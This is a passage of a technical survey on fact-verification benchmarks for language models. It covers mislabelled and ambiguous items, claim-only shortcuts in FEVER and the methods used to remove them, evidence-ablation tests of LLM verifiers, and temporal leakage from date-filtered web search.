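Political scientists have disagreed about what agreement between fact-checkers proves. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, rate predictions about events that haven't happened, and assume that facts leave no room for interpretation. Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler's sample included outlets that don't check facts regularly or consistently, and that they gave no numbers for some of their criticisms. Amazeen also presented a study in which fact-checkers were highly consistent. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, answered that shared political bias could explain such consistency as easily as shared access to the truth.

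Uscinski's point about consistency is right, but it matters more for some claims than others. Anyone can look up congressional salaries without trusting either Snopes or PolitiFact. Claims about the causes of social or economic problems can rarely be checked this way, and fact-checkers disagree about them more. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which three fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt.

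Dataset builders have in practice accepted much of the 2013 critique. AVeriTeC's organisers exclude speculation about the future, and splitting answers into atomic claims deals with statements that contain several facts. But the data still include claims about causes, as well as ratings. After Lim's draft appeared, Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, described assigning a rating as "an editorial, not a scientific, method".

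### Cleaning labels with the help of language models

Seo and colleagues asked how much such problems distort comparisons between verifiers. They collected examples from 14 benchmarks and kept 1,749 after filtering. Each example paired a document with a statement that people had labelled as either attributable to the document or not. Four language models judged every example and gave their reasoning, and the team selected the 40% of examples where at least one model contradicted the human label. Three automated judges, all using GPT-4o-mini, then assessed the reasoning for completeness, coherence and soundness. An example moved to the next stage only if all three approved.

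Five of the researchers inspected the remaining 344 examples, two to an example, and initially agreed on only 52.4% of them. After a second look at some of the disagreements, they found 117 mislabelled and 159 ambiguous. In the other 68, the model was wrong. The team corrected the mislabelled examples and removed the ambiguous ones to make a cleaner benchmark, ClearFacts. The ambiguous examples, with their original labels, became GrayFacts. Missing or indirect context accounted for 37.7% of GrayFacts, vague language for 29.6%, background knowledge for 20.1% and numerical precision for 10.1%.

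Cleaning moved MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically as a verifier, from second place to fifth. The table gives macro F1 out of 100 for the top five of the nine verifiers, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Verifier | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
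| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

The last column looks strange because tossing a coin would score several times higher than 9.4. Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks follow different conventions for ambiguous cases. A simpler explanation is that an example could enter GrayFacts only if a language model had rejected its label, so other language models with similar tendencies were almost certain to do badly against those labels. MiniCheck, which was not used to choose the examples, scored highest.

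The same selection affects ClearFacts. Each correction replaced a human label with the verdict of a language model whose reasoning the researchers had accepted. If all four models agreed with a wrong label, nobody rechecked it. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking to reduce the bias, but o1 comes from the same developer as two of them and may share their tendencies. The inspectors also read a model's reasoning before giving their own opinion, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT without fully trusting it. A better test would have people relabel a random sample without seeing any model's answer.

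Before any of this, a language model had read each statement without its document and filtered out about 42% as ambiguous or unverifiable. A typical example is "Employees have 52 days to accept", which doesn't identify the employees or the offer. In a follow-up test with 100 statements from each benchmark, the filter kept 94 from one and only 15 from another. The 9.1% of examples that the researchers found ambiguous had therefore already passed a filter meant to remove ambiguity. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the original benchmarks. Sentences that depend on the previous one are also common in language models' answers, so accuracy on ClearFacts probably overstates how well a verifier would do on them.

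Parts of the result are still sound. Before cleaning, the verifiers in second to fifth place were within four points of one another, and about one label in six was wrong or debatable, so their order was unreliable. The examples in GrayFacts also seem to be really contested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, neither of which helped to select them, agreed with each other on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts.

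It is less clear that MiniCheck's fall was justified. After cleaning, it still scores higher than o1 on the 11 datasets from an existing collection (86.7 to 85.4). Its main weakness is CoverBench, which requires complex reasoning over material such as tables. It trailed o1 there by nearly 18 points even before any labels were changed.

A verifier's prompt also affects which statements it judges attributable. GPT-4o called 83.0% of the linguistically ambiguous statements attributable when its prompt contained no worked examples, but 57.4% when it contained nine. A developer who writes a prompt for such a model to score answers is therefore choosing a standard of support, perhaps without noticing.

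### What each remedy gives up

One response is to add labels. AVeriTeC's fourth verdict at least separates Griffith's emissions claim from a plain falsehood. But it covers both sources that contradict each other and speakers who leave something out, and a user would want to respond to these differently. Finer scales would separate them but reduce agreement among annotators. The largest group of mismatches between Snopes and PolitiFact came from Snopes's extra ratings. Rare labels also leave too few examples to learn from or test on.

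Soft labels keep the annotators' votes instead of forcing a winner. If three of five annotators choose "supported" and two choose "not enough evidence", the label becomes 0.6 and 0.4. Training then minimises

loss = −Σ q(y) × log p(y)

where q(y) is the share of annotators who chose verdict y and p(y) is the probability the verifier gives it. The loss is lowest when the two match, so the verifier learns to be unsure where people were divided. A majority label would set q to 1 for "supported" and push the verifier towards certainty.

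In 2021, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues settled on single labels for the search-query claims with a statistical method that weights annotators by their estimated reliability, and dropped the 5% of annotations with the most uncertainty. A later version of the dataset, AmbiFC, keeps the disagreement, and its verifiers are trained on the distribution of annotators' answers.

Five votes are a small sample, however. If 60% of all competent readers would say "supported" and the rest "not enough evidence", a majority of a five-person panel will still choose "not enough evidence" 32% of the time. Soft labels reduce the effect of this sampling error but don't remove it. They also don't record why annotators disagreed. A 3–2 vote could mean that two people misread the page, or that two assumed a claim about the drinking age referred to America. A soft label of 0.6 also doesn't mean that the claim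 has a 60% chance of being true, although a training procedure that uses the label as a reward would treat it much like that probability.

Removing ambiguous items takes little effort and makes scores easier to interpret. FEVER's team excluded 7.6% of altered claims as too vague or ambiguous, according to Vlachos. But the score then no longer covers claims of that kind, which users will still encounter. If a language model chooses which items to remove, the benchmark may also shift towards that model's opinions.

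A written justification loses the least information. Two sentences can give both readings of the drinking-age claim and show which one the writer relied on. The professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) wanted this kind of explanation, including where the claim came from and what it implied. The study's system for generating such articles did better than earlier text generators but much worse than experts. It was given the verdict and only had to defend it. One expert complained that language models invent arguments to fit a verdict, and a fluent defence of a wrong verdict may be more harmful than a label alone. Justifications are also hard to score automatically, which makes them awkward to use as a training signal.

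Staliunaite and Vlachos (2025), in *Dis2Dis*, propose rewriting the claim instead, to spell out an interpretation the evidence clearly supports. "The legal drinking age is 18" would become "the legal drinking age in the United Kingdom is 18". Rewriting a politician's statement this way is risky, because the new version may be more accurate than what the politician meant, which would hide the original error. The method suits a language model's own draft much better, because the model can change the sentence before anyone reads it, and the user gets the more precise version.

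## How did systems score well without reading the evidence?

Even an undisputed label is a poor test if a model can guess it without using the evidence. Researchers check for this by training a classifier on claims and verdicts alone and comparing its accuracy with chance. A verdict describes how a claim relates to some evidence, so this classifier should beat chance only if the claims themselves contain clues to the verdict.

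In FEVER, models could often predict the verdict from the claim alone. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested this with BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapted for classification. Without the evidence, BERT chose the right verdict for 61.7% of claims, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and scored only eight points below a leading system that read the evidence. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020) reported 61.5% for a newer model, RoBERTa, when it read only the claim, and 88.9% when it also read the evidence. RoBERTa could therefore achieve about half of its improvement over guessing from the claim alone.

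### Where the clues came from

FEVER's annotators made false claims by altering true ones, often with a negation. In the training set, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims, although only about a fifth of all claims are refuted. The share is even higher for "refused to", "failed to" and "unable to".

Schuster and colleagues found these phrases with a measure called local mutual information. For a phrase w and a verdict l,

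LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here p(w, l) is the share of all phrase occurrences that are w in a claim with verdict l, p(l | w) is the share of w's occurrences that have verdict l, and p(l) is that verdict's overall share. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 occurrences of two-word phrases, a quarter of them in refuted claims. "Did not" occurs 100 times, 83 of them in refuted claims, so its LMI is 0.0083 × log(0.83 / 0.25) ≈ 0.01. A phrase that occurs only twice, both times in refuted claims, has an LMI of 0.0002 × log(1 / 0.25) ≈ 0.0003. Ranking by p(l | w) alone would put the rare phrase first, but a model gains far more from learning about "did not".

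BERT might also have learned some of the answers from its training text, which included Wikipedia. To estimate how much prior knowledge mattered, Schuster and colleagues trained an older claim-only model twice, once with random initial word embeddings and once with embeddings learned from a large body of text, which carry some knowledge of the world. Accuracy was 54.1% with the random embeddings and 57.3% with the learned ones, so most of the advantage over guessing remained without prior knowledge. This is weaker evidence about BERT, which started with more knowledge than the older model.

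### The symmetric test set

Schuster and colleagues then built a test in which the claim's wording can't help. They took a claim with its evidence and wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that reversed the facts. Combining them gives four pairs:

| Claim | Evidence calls Telemundo a Spanish-language network (real) | Evidence calls it an English-language network (invented) |
|---|---|---|
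| "Telemundo is an English-language television network" | refuted | supported |
| "Telemundo is a Spanish-language television network" | supported | refuted |

Each claim appears once with each verdict, and so does each piece of evidence, so a model that reads only the claim or only the evidence will be right half the time. The full set has 956 claim-evidence pairs, built from 239 original pairs.

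BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims to 58.3% on the symmetric pairs. Two other models that read the evidence also scored below 60%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the models had learned only a little from the evidence.

Because half the evidence in the set is false, the drop could come from either memorized facts or a learned association between certain words and verdicts. A model that has memorized that Telemundo broadcasts in Spanish will fail on the invented passage even if it has never learned to associate "did not" with "refuted". The set therefore measures whether a model follows the evidence, but a low score doesn't show why the model failed to follow it.

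### Training a model to ignore the clues

One remedy, used by Schuster and colleagues, is to weight the training examples so that each phrase is roughly equally common under every verdict. In FEVER, this lowered the refuted share of claims containing "did not" to 35%. If 83 of 100 such claims were refuted, each of the other 17 would have to count about nine times to reach that share. After reweighting, BERT's score on the symmetric set rose only from 58.3% to 61.6%, and its FEVER score fell to 84.6%.

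Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, got more from a method called product of experts. They trained a claim-only model alongside the main one and multiplied the two models' probabilities:

p(verdict) ∝ p(verdict from claim alone) × p(verdict from main model)

Suppose the claim-only model gives "refuted" a probability of 0.9 and "supported" 0.1, while the main model gives each 0.5. The combined probability of "refuted" is 0.9. If the claim is refuted, the error is 0.1, so the main model learns little from an example the claim-only model already gets right. If the claim is supported, the error is 0.9 and the main model learns nine times as much. After training, the developers discard the claim-only model. This method raised BERT's score on the symmetric set from 56.5% to 66.3% without lowering its FEVER score.

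That method requires someone to know where the clues are. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, replaced the claim-only model with a very small language model that saw the whole example, because they expected a weak model to learn the easy clues first. They tested it on natural language inference, a similar task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In 43% of the small model's 1,000 most confident errors, a negation had misled it into predicting a contradiction. Training BERT against the small model raised BERT's accuracy from 27% to 56% on examples designed to defeat a word-overlap clue, but lowered it by about three points on ordinary examples.

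Thorne and Vlachos instead took trained models and trained them further on about 700 symmetric examples. BERT's accuracy on other symmetric pairs rose from 74.8% to 87.1%, but its FEVER accuracy fell from 86.9% to 78.8%. Adding a penalty for changing the parameters that mattered most to the original task kept FEVER accuracy at 82.2% and still gave 85.1% on the symmetric pairs. These gains can't be compared directly with the others, because they were measured on a later, larger release of the set, on which BERT already did much better before the extra training. Some of the loss on FEVER also arose because the extra examples used only two of its three verdicts.

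### VitaminC and nearly identical evidence

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, changed the training data. Their dataset, VitaminC, starts from Wikipedia edits that altered a fact. In one, an editor updated worldwide sales of the Toyota Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. Annotators wrote one claim that put sales below 5 million and another that put them above, so each version of the Wikipedia sentence supports one claim and refutes the other. They avoided copying exact figures where possible so that a model couldn't just look for matching numbers.

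Annotators examined 304,671 edited sentences and found a factual change in 107,056. VitaminC also includes pairs made in the same way as the symmetric set, for a total of nearly 489,000 claim-evidence pairs.

A verifier trained only on FEVER changed its verdict in 56% of cases when Schuster and colleagues swapped the evidence for a contrasting passage. Adding VitaminC to its training raised this to 86%. Accuracy also rose from 81.2% to 91.6% on the symmetric set and from 62.0% to 68.8% on claims that competitors had written to fool FEVER models, while accuracy on FEVER itself fell by less than a point. Results on both harder tests still improved when the researchers kept the training set at 100,000 examples and replaced FEVER examples with VitaminC ones, so the extra volume of data doesn't explain the gains.

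This is probably the most useful result of the debiasing work for anyone training a verifier now. The best of the reweighting methods above raised BERT's score on the symmetric set by about ten points, to 66%, while contrasting evidence makes the clue useless from the start. It also suits a task that language models' verifiers face constantly, noticing that a cited page gives a slightly different number.

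### When the claim alone does better

Dataset builders can also look for clues while annotators are still working. Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) did this for *FEVEROUS*, a dataset of 87,026 claims checked against Wikipedia text and tables, by monitoring associations between words and verdicts. They told annotators whether the first claim in each set of three should be true or false, and required evidence even for "not enough information" claims so that missing evidence wouldn't reveal the verdict. A BERT model given only the claims was 58% accurate, compared with 56% for always choosing the most common verdict.

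That is a large improvement on FEVER, though the two gaps aren't quite comparable. FEVER's evaluation data has equal numbers of each verdict, so any useful clue raises accuracy. In FEVEROUS, the most common verdict accounts for 56% of claims, so a clue changes an answer only if it is strong enough to outweigh that default. Macro F1 would have been a stricter test.

On some collections of real claims, hiding the text actually helped. Thorne and Vlachos report these accuracies for RoBERTa:

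| Dataset | Claim only | Claim and accompanying text |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, three verdicts | 61.5% | 88.9% |
| FEVER, supported or refuted | 79.1% | 92.2% |
| MultiFC | 46.0% | 44.8% |
| Liar-Plus, full scale | 28.7% | 20.5% |
| Liar-Plus, true or false | 72.6% | 70.5% |

They explain that the text in MultiFC and Liar-Plus isn't really evidence, and that the clues in the claims reflect political viewpoints rather than annotators' habits. This is plausible for MultiFC, whose text comes from web searches. Glockner and colleagues found something similar on its Snopes claims, where a claim-only model beat an evidence-only one when the search results didn't leak the answer, and did at least as well when they did. On PolitiFact claims, however, the evidence-only model did much better.

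The explanation is less convincing for Liar-Plus, which adds text from the journalists' own fact-checks to LIAR. That text should help a great deal. The model's score of 20.5% is about what it would get by always guessing the most common LIAR rating, so it may have failed to train. *Entailed Opinion Matters* (2025) also casts doubt on the explanation. On a related dataset, LIAR-RAW, removing justifications that a language model had written from the evidence cut macro F1 by more than half.

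Poor retrieval can produce the same pattern. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on four datasets. On ClimateCheck, which pairs social-media posts about climate with scientific abstracts, a model that saw only the claim was the most accurate, at 61.8%. It beat language models that read retrieved abstracts, as well as the system that won AVeriTeC's 2025 competition. The claim-only model had an advantage because it was trained on ClimateCheck's labels. But the language models were also less accurate with retrieved abstracts than with no evidence, and across the study, replacing retrieved evidence with the annotators' evidence added 14 to 22 points.

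### What if the model simply knows?

A model can also judge a claim correctly without evidence because it has relevant knowledge. *End-to-End Multimodal Fact-Checking and Explanation Generation* (2022) gives the example "Paying taxes is optional!!", which can be judged without looking anything up. Large language models store much more knowledge than this example requires. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 76.7 out of 100 on AVeriTeC claims without any documents, on a measure that combines precision and recall. A much smaller model, Phi-4-mini, scored 53 without documents and 72 with them. GPT-4.1's score may be inflated, since many of the fact-checks were online before it was trained. On simple statements about cities, Phi-4-mini scored about the same without documents (96) as with them (95).

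Such knowledge is a legitimate way to reach a true verdict, not a dataset artefact, but it is still a problem in a verifier. "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", an example from the 2019 debiasing study, was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won in July of that year, and a model that learned the old answer will keep giving it. Users also can't inspect a model's memory as they can a cited page. In training, a verifier that judges from memory will reward a language model for repeating a misconception if both learned it from the same web pages.

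### Do language-model verifiers follow the page?

The updated version of the claim-only test removes evidence from a verifier that has already used it. In experiments by Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, a verifier gives a verdict and cites the sentences behind it. The researchers delete those sentences, ask again, and repeat this four times. A verifier that relies on the page should switch to "not enough information", and its accuracy against the original label should fall to zero. On FEVER, it often didn't:

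| Verifier | Accuracy with all evidence | Share of that accuracy left after first deletion | After fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with deletions | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

The figures after one deletion overstate the problem, because another sentence on the page may support the same verdict. Such a sentence is less likely to remain after four deletions.

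Deng and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy to memory, but the model with ordinary fine-tuning could have been relying on the phrases "did not" and "failed to", as BERT had in 2019. Its training included only supported and refuted claims, so it never learned when to answer "not enough information". After the first deletion it was still right about 86% of the time, not far above the 79% that Thorne and Vlachos's claim-only model achieved with the same two verdicts.

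The successful version trained on each example twice, once unchanged and once with the evidence deleted and "not enough information" as the right answer. This carried over to three other datasets, although its accuracy on climate claims was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

How well a verifier recognises insufficient evidence depends heavily on how developers construct the training examples that lack it. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained a verifier on examples in which a fixed placeholder stood in for missing evidence. The verifier recognised the placeholder perfectly but failed on all 54 test cases in which people had confirmed that the evidence was related to the claim but insufficient, usually by calling the claim supported. Training on passages that closely resembled the claim without settling it raised the success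 rate to 69%. Placeholder training is an extreme case, but the failure it produces is serious for retrieval-grounded answers, where a weak citation is usually a page on the right subject that doesn't contain the fact.

Following the page isn't always right either. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, measured how often accurate evidence corrected a model's wrong verdict, and how often a model kept a right verdict when the evidence was false. They combined the two rates as

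margin = correction rate + persistence rate − 1

DeepSeek-V3 had the best margin of the seven models, at +0.235, and Llama 3 8B had the worst, at −0.661. A verifier that always followed the text would have a correction rate of 1 and a persistence rate of 0, for a margin of zero. Five of the seven models scored below zero, so they neither followed the text reliably nor judged well enough when to overrule it. Errors were harder to correct when the model was confident, as measured by its consistency across repeated runs. Accurate evidence led DeepSeek-V3 to change its answer in 67% of cases where it had been wrong and inconsistent, but in only 41% where it had given the same wrong answer every time.

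Deng and colleagues would count persistence as a failure, while Sun and colleagues count it as a success when the evidence is false. They disagree because a single verdict is used to cover both whether the evidence supports a claim and whether the claim is true. A citation verifier should report whether the page supports the claim, even if the page is wrong, and a separate check should assess the page's reliability.

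Developers usually try to make a model rely on the evidence by telling it to. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) prompts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with "Judge only from the supplied evidence. Do not use outside knowledge." Such instructions may work well on a model that strong, but they don't work on every model. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) told two small language models in the prompt that any source they received was correct. When given a source, one model accepted 99% of new true facts but only 30% of true updates to something it already believed. The other accepted 65% and 40%.

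### Length, formatting and confidence

Language models that grade whole answers respond to other surface features too. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a study of spoken conversation, found a preference for longer responses of 17.3% among language-model judges and 12.9% among people. But for answers about polymer design, *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found only weak correlations between length and score, at most 0.15. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five models preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose in 73% to 97% of comparisons, while people did so in 57%. The human figure is rough because it comes from only two people and 30 pairs.

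These judges were choosing the better answer, which is a more subjective task than deciding whether a passage supports one short claim. Splitting an answer into atomic claims removes most of its formatting and length before it reaches the verifier, but confident wording can remain. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) provides 2,000 instances for testing this, with answers in plain, confident and hedged versions. One version begins "I am confident that". A reward that scored the confident version higher would teach a model to sound sure whether or not it was right.

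A judge with such a preference can still look accurate if the preferred feature usually accompanies the right answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) shows this with models that compare answers about images and tend to favour the more informative one. The models were over 65% accurate when that preference pointed to the wrong answer in 32% of cases. When the researchers changed the test so that the preference was misleading half the time, accuracy fell to just above chance. Developers could test a factuality reward the same way, by making the longer or more confident answer wrong half the time.

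## What happens when facts and evidence change over time?

A verdict applies as of a particular date, even when the dataset doesn't record one, and time can make it unreliable in several ways. The fact can change. For example, "Finland is not a member of NATO" was true until 2023. The evidence about a past event can also change. The subjects of claims change too, so a verifier trained on one year's rumours has to handle unfamiliar names the next year. Finally, a test can include evidence that didn't exist when the claim was made, as when a system checks a claim from 2020 against pages written in 2021.

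Temporal drift includes changes in the facts, the evidence and the subjects of claims, and a working fact-checker has to keep up with all of them. Temporal leakage, the use of information that did not exist when someone made the claim, is a problem only in tests. Someone who asks whether Finland is in NATO wants the newest page, but a researcher testing how a system would handle a fresh rumour has to withhold pages published after the rumour began.

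### The laboratory-origin claim

In September 2020, Li-Meng Yan said on American television that the virus behind COVID-19 was designed in a laboratory. PolitiFact's *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory* (2020) rejected the claim, relying partly on researchers who said the virus could not have been manipulated. On 17 May 2021, the editors removed the article from PolitiFact's database because the researchers' assertion was now more widely disputed. They described the claim as "unsupported by evidence and in dispute", which is close to the verdict "not enough evidence".

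On 8 February 2021, Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured" to the list of false claims it would remove. On 26 May it stopped removing the claim, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin". Both dates come from Rosen (2020), *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, a page to which the company kept adding dated notes. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) dates the removals to April 2020. But according to Rosen, Facebook at that time removed only misinformation that could lead to imminent physical harm, while it put warning labels on posts that fact-checkers had rated false and showed them to fewer people.

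The virus's origin is a fixed event, so the change was in people's assessment of the evidence. The question remains unsettled, and Carlson (2026) was still covering the debate in *Animal spillover?* in July 2026. The wording also matters, because a virus could have escaped from a laboratory without anyone having manufactured it.

A dataset that copied PolitiFact's verdict in 2020 would label Yan's claim "refuted", while one that used the editors' note of May 2021 would probably label it "not enough evidence". Each label would accurately reflect PolitiFact's position at the time, but a verifier trained on the earlier one would learn to reject a claim that PolitiFact no longer rejects.

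### Fact-checks among the evidence

The most damaging kind of later knowledge is a published fact-check of the same claim. Glockner and colleagues call evidence leaked if it contains information that existed only after someone had verified the claim. They looked for leaked evidence in MultiFC, a dataset whose evidence comes from Google searches, by matching patterns in the web addresses and text. Of 16,244 false or misleading claims, 11,267 (69.7%) had at least one leaked item.

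Blocking fact-checkers' websites would not have prevented many of these leaks. One leak involved the claim that the country singer Merle Haggard had left his entire estate to an LGBT group. It came from a Pinterest page that described the story as "fake news".

The 69.7% is probably too low. When the researchers read the evidence for 100 of the claims their patterns had flagged, 97 really did have a leak. But so did 32 of 100 claims that the patterns had passed as clean. Applying those rates to the whole collection gives

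0.697 × 0.97 + 0.303 × 0.32 ≈ 0.77

or about 77% of the false claims.

Glockner and colleagues then trained BERT to predict verdicts and scored it separately on claims with and without a detected leak. The table gives micro-F1, which equals accuracy when each claim has exactly one verdict.

| Source of claims | What BERT read | Leak detected | No leak detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | claim and evidence | 59.3 | 25.9 |
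| PolitiFact | evidence only | 59.2 | 23.0 |
| Snopes | claim and evidence | 68.7 | 57.2 |
| Snopes | evidence only | 67.6 | 53.7 |

On PolitiFact claims with leaked evidence, hiding the claim made no difference to BERT's performance, because the evidence in effect gave it someone else's verdict. The gap between the two columns is smaller on Snopes, where most claims are false and a model can do fairly well by always predicting "false". The columns contain different claims, which could account for some of the gap, but the researchers also tested the same claims with leaked and with clean evidence and confirmed the effect.

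AVeriTeC's organisers tried to avoid this problem by admitting only pages that were online before the claim. In 2024, a date-format error let later pages, including fact-checks, into the knowledge store for some of the 1,215 newest test claims. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* compares scores on the newest claims with scores on the 1,000 older ones, which the error did not affect. The average rose from 0.27 on the older claims to 0.30 on the newest, and the ranking hardly changed, so the organisers concluded that the error had no major effect on any group of teams.

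Their own table gives some reason to doubt this. The twelve teams listed as using the knowledge store scored about five points higher on the newer claims, on average, and two of them scored ten points higher. The three teams that searched Google instead scored slightly lower on the newer claims. Three teams are too few to settle the question, and a live search can also return fact-checks, but the difference is in the direction we would expect if the leaked pages helped. The organisers have since released a corrected store.

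### Why date filters let later pages through

Correct date formats wouldn't have solved the whole problem, because search engines' date filters don't reliably exclude later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for evidence on 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes, using Google's "before:" filter set to the day each question opened. Of the 38,879 pages they collected, a third contained information from after that day. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave strong evidence of the outcome, and for 41%, a page stated the answer outright. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%.

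The percentages are approximate because a language model did the grading, and it agreed exactly with human annotators on 76% of a sample. Most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

The later information got in by several routes. One page was a missile database from 2017, but its editors had kept adding launches until 2023. Another was a 2016 article with nothing recent in its main text, but a list of related stories next to it mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023. A third page mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023 but listed its last update as 2020, so software that double-checks the date printed on each page would have accepted it.

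An omission can also give away the answer. One question, opened in 2021, was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The filtered search returned a timeline of conflict between the two countries that ran to 2025 and did not mention a war.

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

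Here p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. On 93 questions, a language model scored 0.242 with leak-free pages, hardly better than always saying 50%, and 0.108 with pages that revealed the outcome or nearly did. The test included only questions for which at least one page stated the answer, so the average benefit from leaks across all questions would be smaller.

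Even a search that returned only old text could pass on later knowledge through its ranking. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022. The top results are about conflict in the Middle East, which nobody would have associated with the date before the 2023 attack on Israel. A similar search for "June 18" returns ordinary pages about the date.

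Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, checked whether such material affects a model's reasoning. They split the model's written explanation of a forecast into atomic claims, estimated how much each claim had moved the forecast, and calculated

leaked share = (influence of claims nobody could have known yet) / (influence of all claims)

The leaked share is the percentage of the claims' total influence that comes from claims depending on later information. If three claims have influences of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first depends on later information, the leaked share is 60%. The test questions had outcomes that came after the models' training, so the models could not have memorised those outcomes. Without a search, the leaked share was at most 0.6% for three language models. With a date-filtered search, it was between 16.7% and 18.5%. Checking the date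 of every claim separately, and searching again when a claim failed the check, reduced it to between 2.7% and 4.2%.

These are forecasting experiments, whereas a fact-checker's questions are usually about things that have already happened. Pages published before the claim often contain the answers, so later pages have less to add. But edited pages, sidebars and wrong dates are just as common in searches for evidence about claims.

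### How much does later evidence help a verifier?

Lu and Setiawan tried to measure this directly on AVeriTeC. The dataset records only when someone archived each evidence page, so they looked for publication dates in the pages' web addresses and code. They found a reasonably trustworthy date for 2,232 of 5,565 answers. Of those dates, 419 (18.8%) were later than the claim, although AVeriTeC's rules required earlier pages. Nobody checked a sample of the recovered dates by hand, so the true figure could be somewhat different.

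Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, then judged claims as supported or refuted. In one condition it read only evidence known to predate the claim, and in the other it could read any of the evidence.

| Claims | Number | Dated, pre-claim evidence only | Any evidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence datable to before the claim | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| Some evidence datable to before the claim | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |
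| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 |

For the claims in the first row, the date limit left the model with no evidence, so the 9.0 points are the difference between having evidence and having none. Lu and Setiawan therefore treat the 3.1 points as the most that strict hindsight could account for, since the date limit also removed pages that had no date.

The introduction to their paper describes the gap as 6.3 points, "of which 3.1 is strict hindsight", but the 3.1 points apply only to the 1,152 claims in the second row. Those claims contribute 3.1 × 1,152 / 2,513 ≈ 1.4 points to the overall gap. The other 4.9 points come from claims with no dated evidence. Some of that may be hindsight too, if the missing pages appeared after the claim, but nobody knows how many did. Of the evidence the model read without a date limit, only 7.7% had a trustworthy date after the claim. Another 40.1% had only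 a late archive copy, which doesn't show when the page first appeared, and 20.2% had no date. The effect of hindsight on AVeriTeC could therefore be anywhere from close to zero to about six points.

The test's labels are also flawed. Lu and Setiawan dropped the claims labelled "not enough evidence" and kept the original verdicts for the rest, even when the date limit had removed all the evidence. A careful verifier without evidence should answer "not enough evidence", but the model had to choose between "supported" and "refuted". Anyone who limits evidence by date needs people to relabel the claims using the evidence that remains.

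Lu and Setiawan found no clear effect on QuanTemp++, where the gap was 0.05 points. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) introduced this dataset of about 15,000 claims involving numbers or dates. Its builders used the "before:" filter and removed results from more than 150 fact-checking domains. A large gap was hardly possible because the model read such similar evidence with and without a date limit. About 91% of the evidence it read without the limit also passed the limit, and for 70% of claims the evidence was identical.

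QuanTemp++ may still have leakage. Lu and Setiawan took most of its dates from web addresses and search results, so an old page with new text would count as old and appear in both conditions. El Lahib and colleagues found that many such pages got through the same filter. The search queries also reflected some hindsight, because a language model wrote them after reading the fact-checkers' finished justifications.

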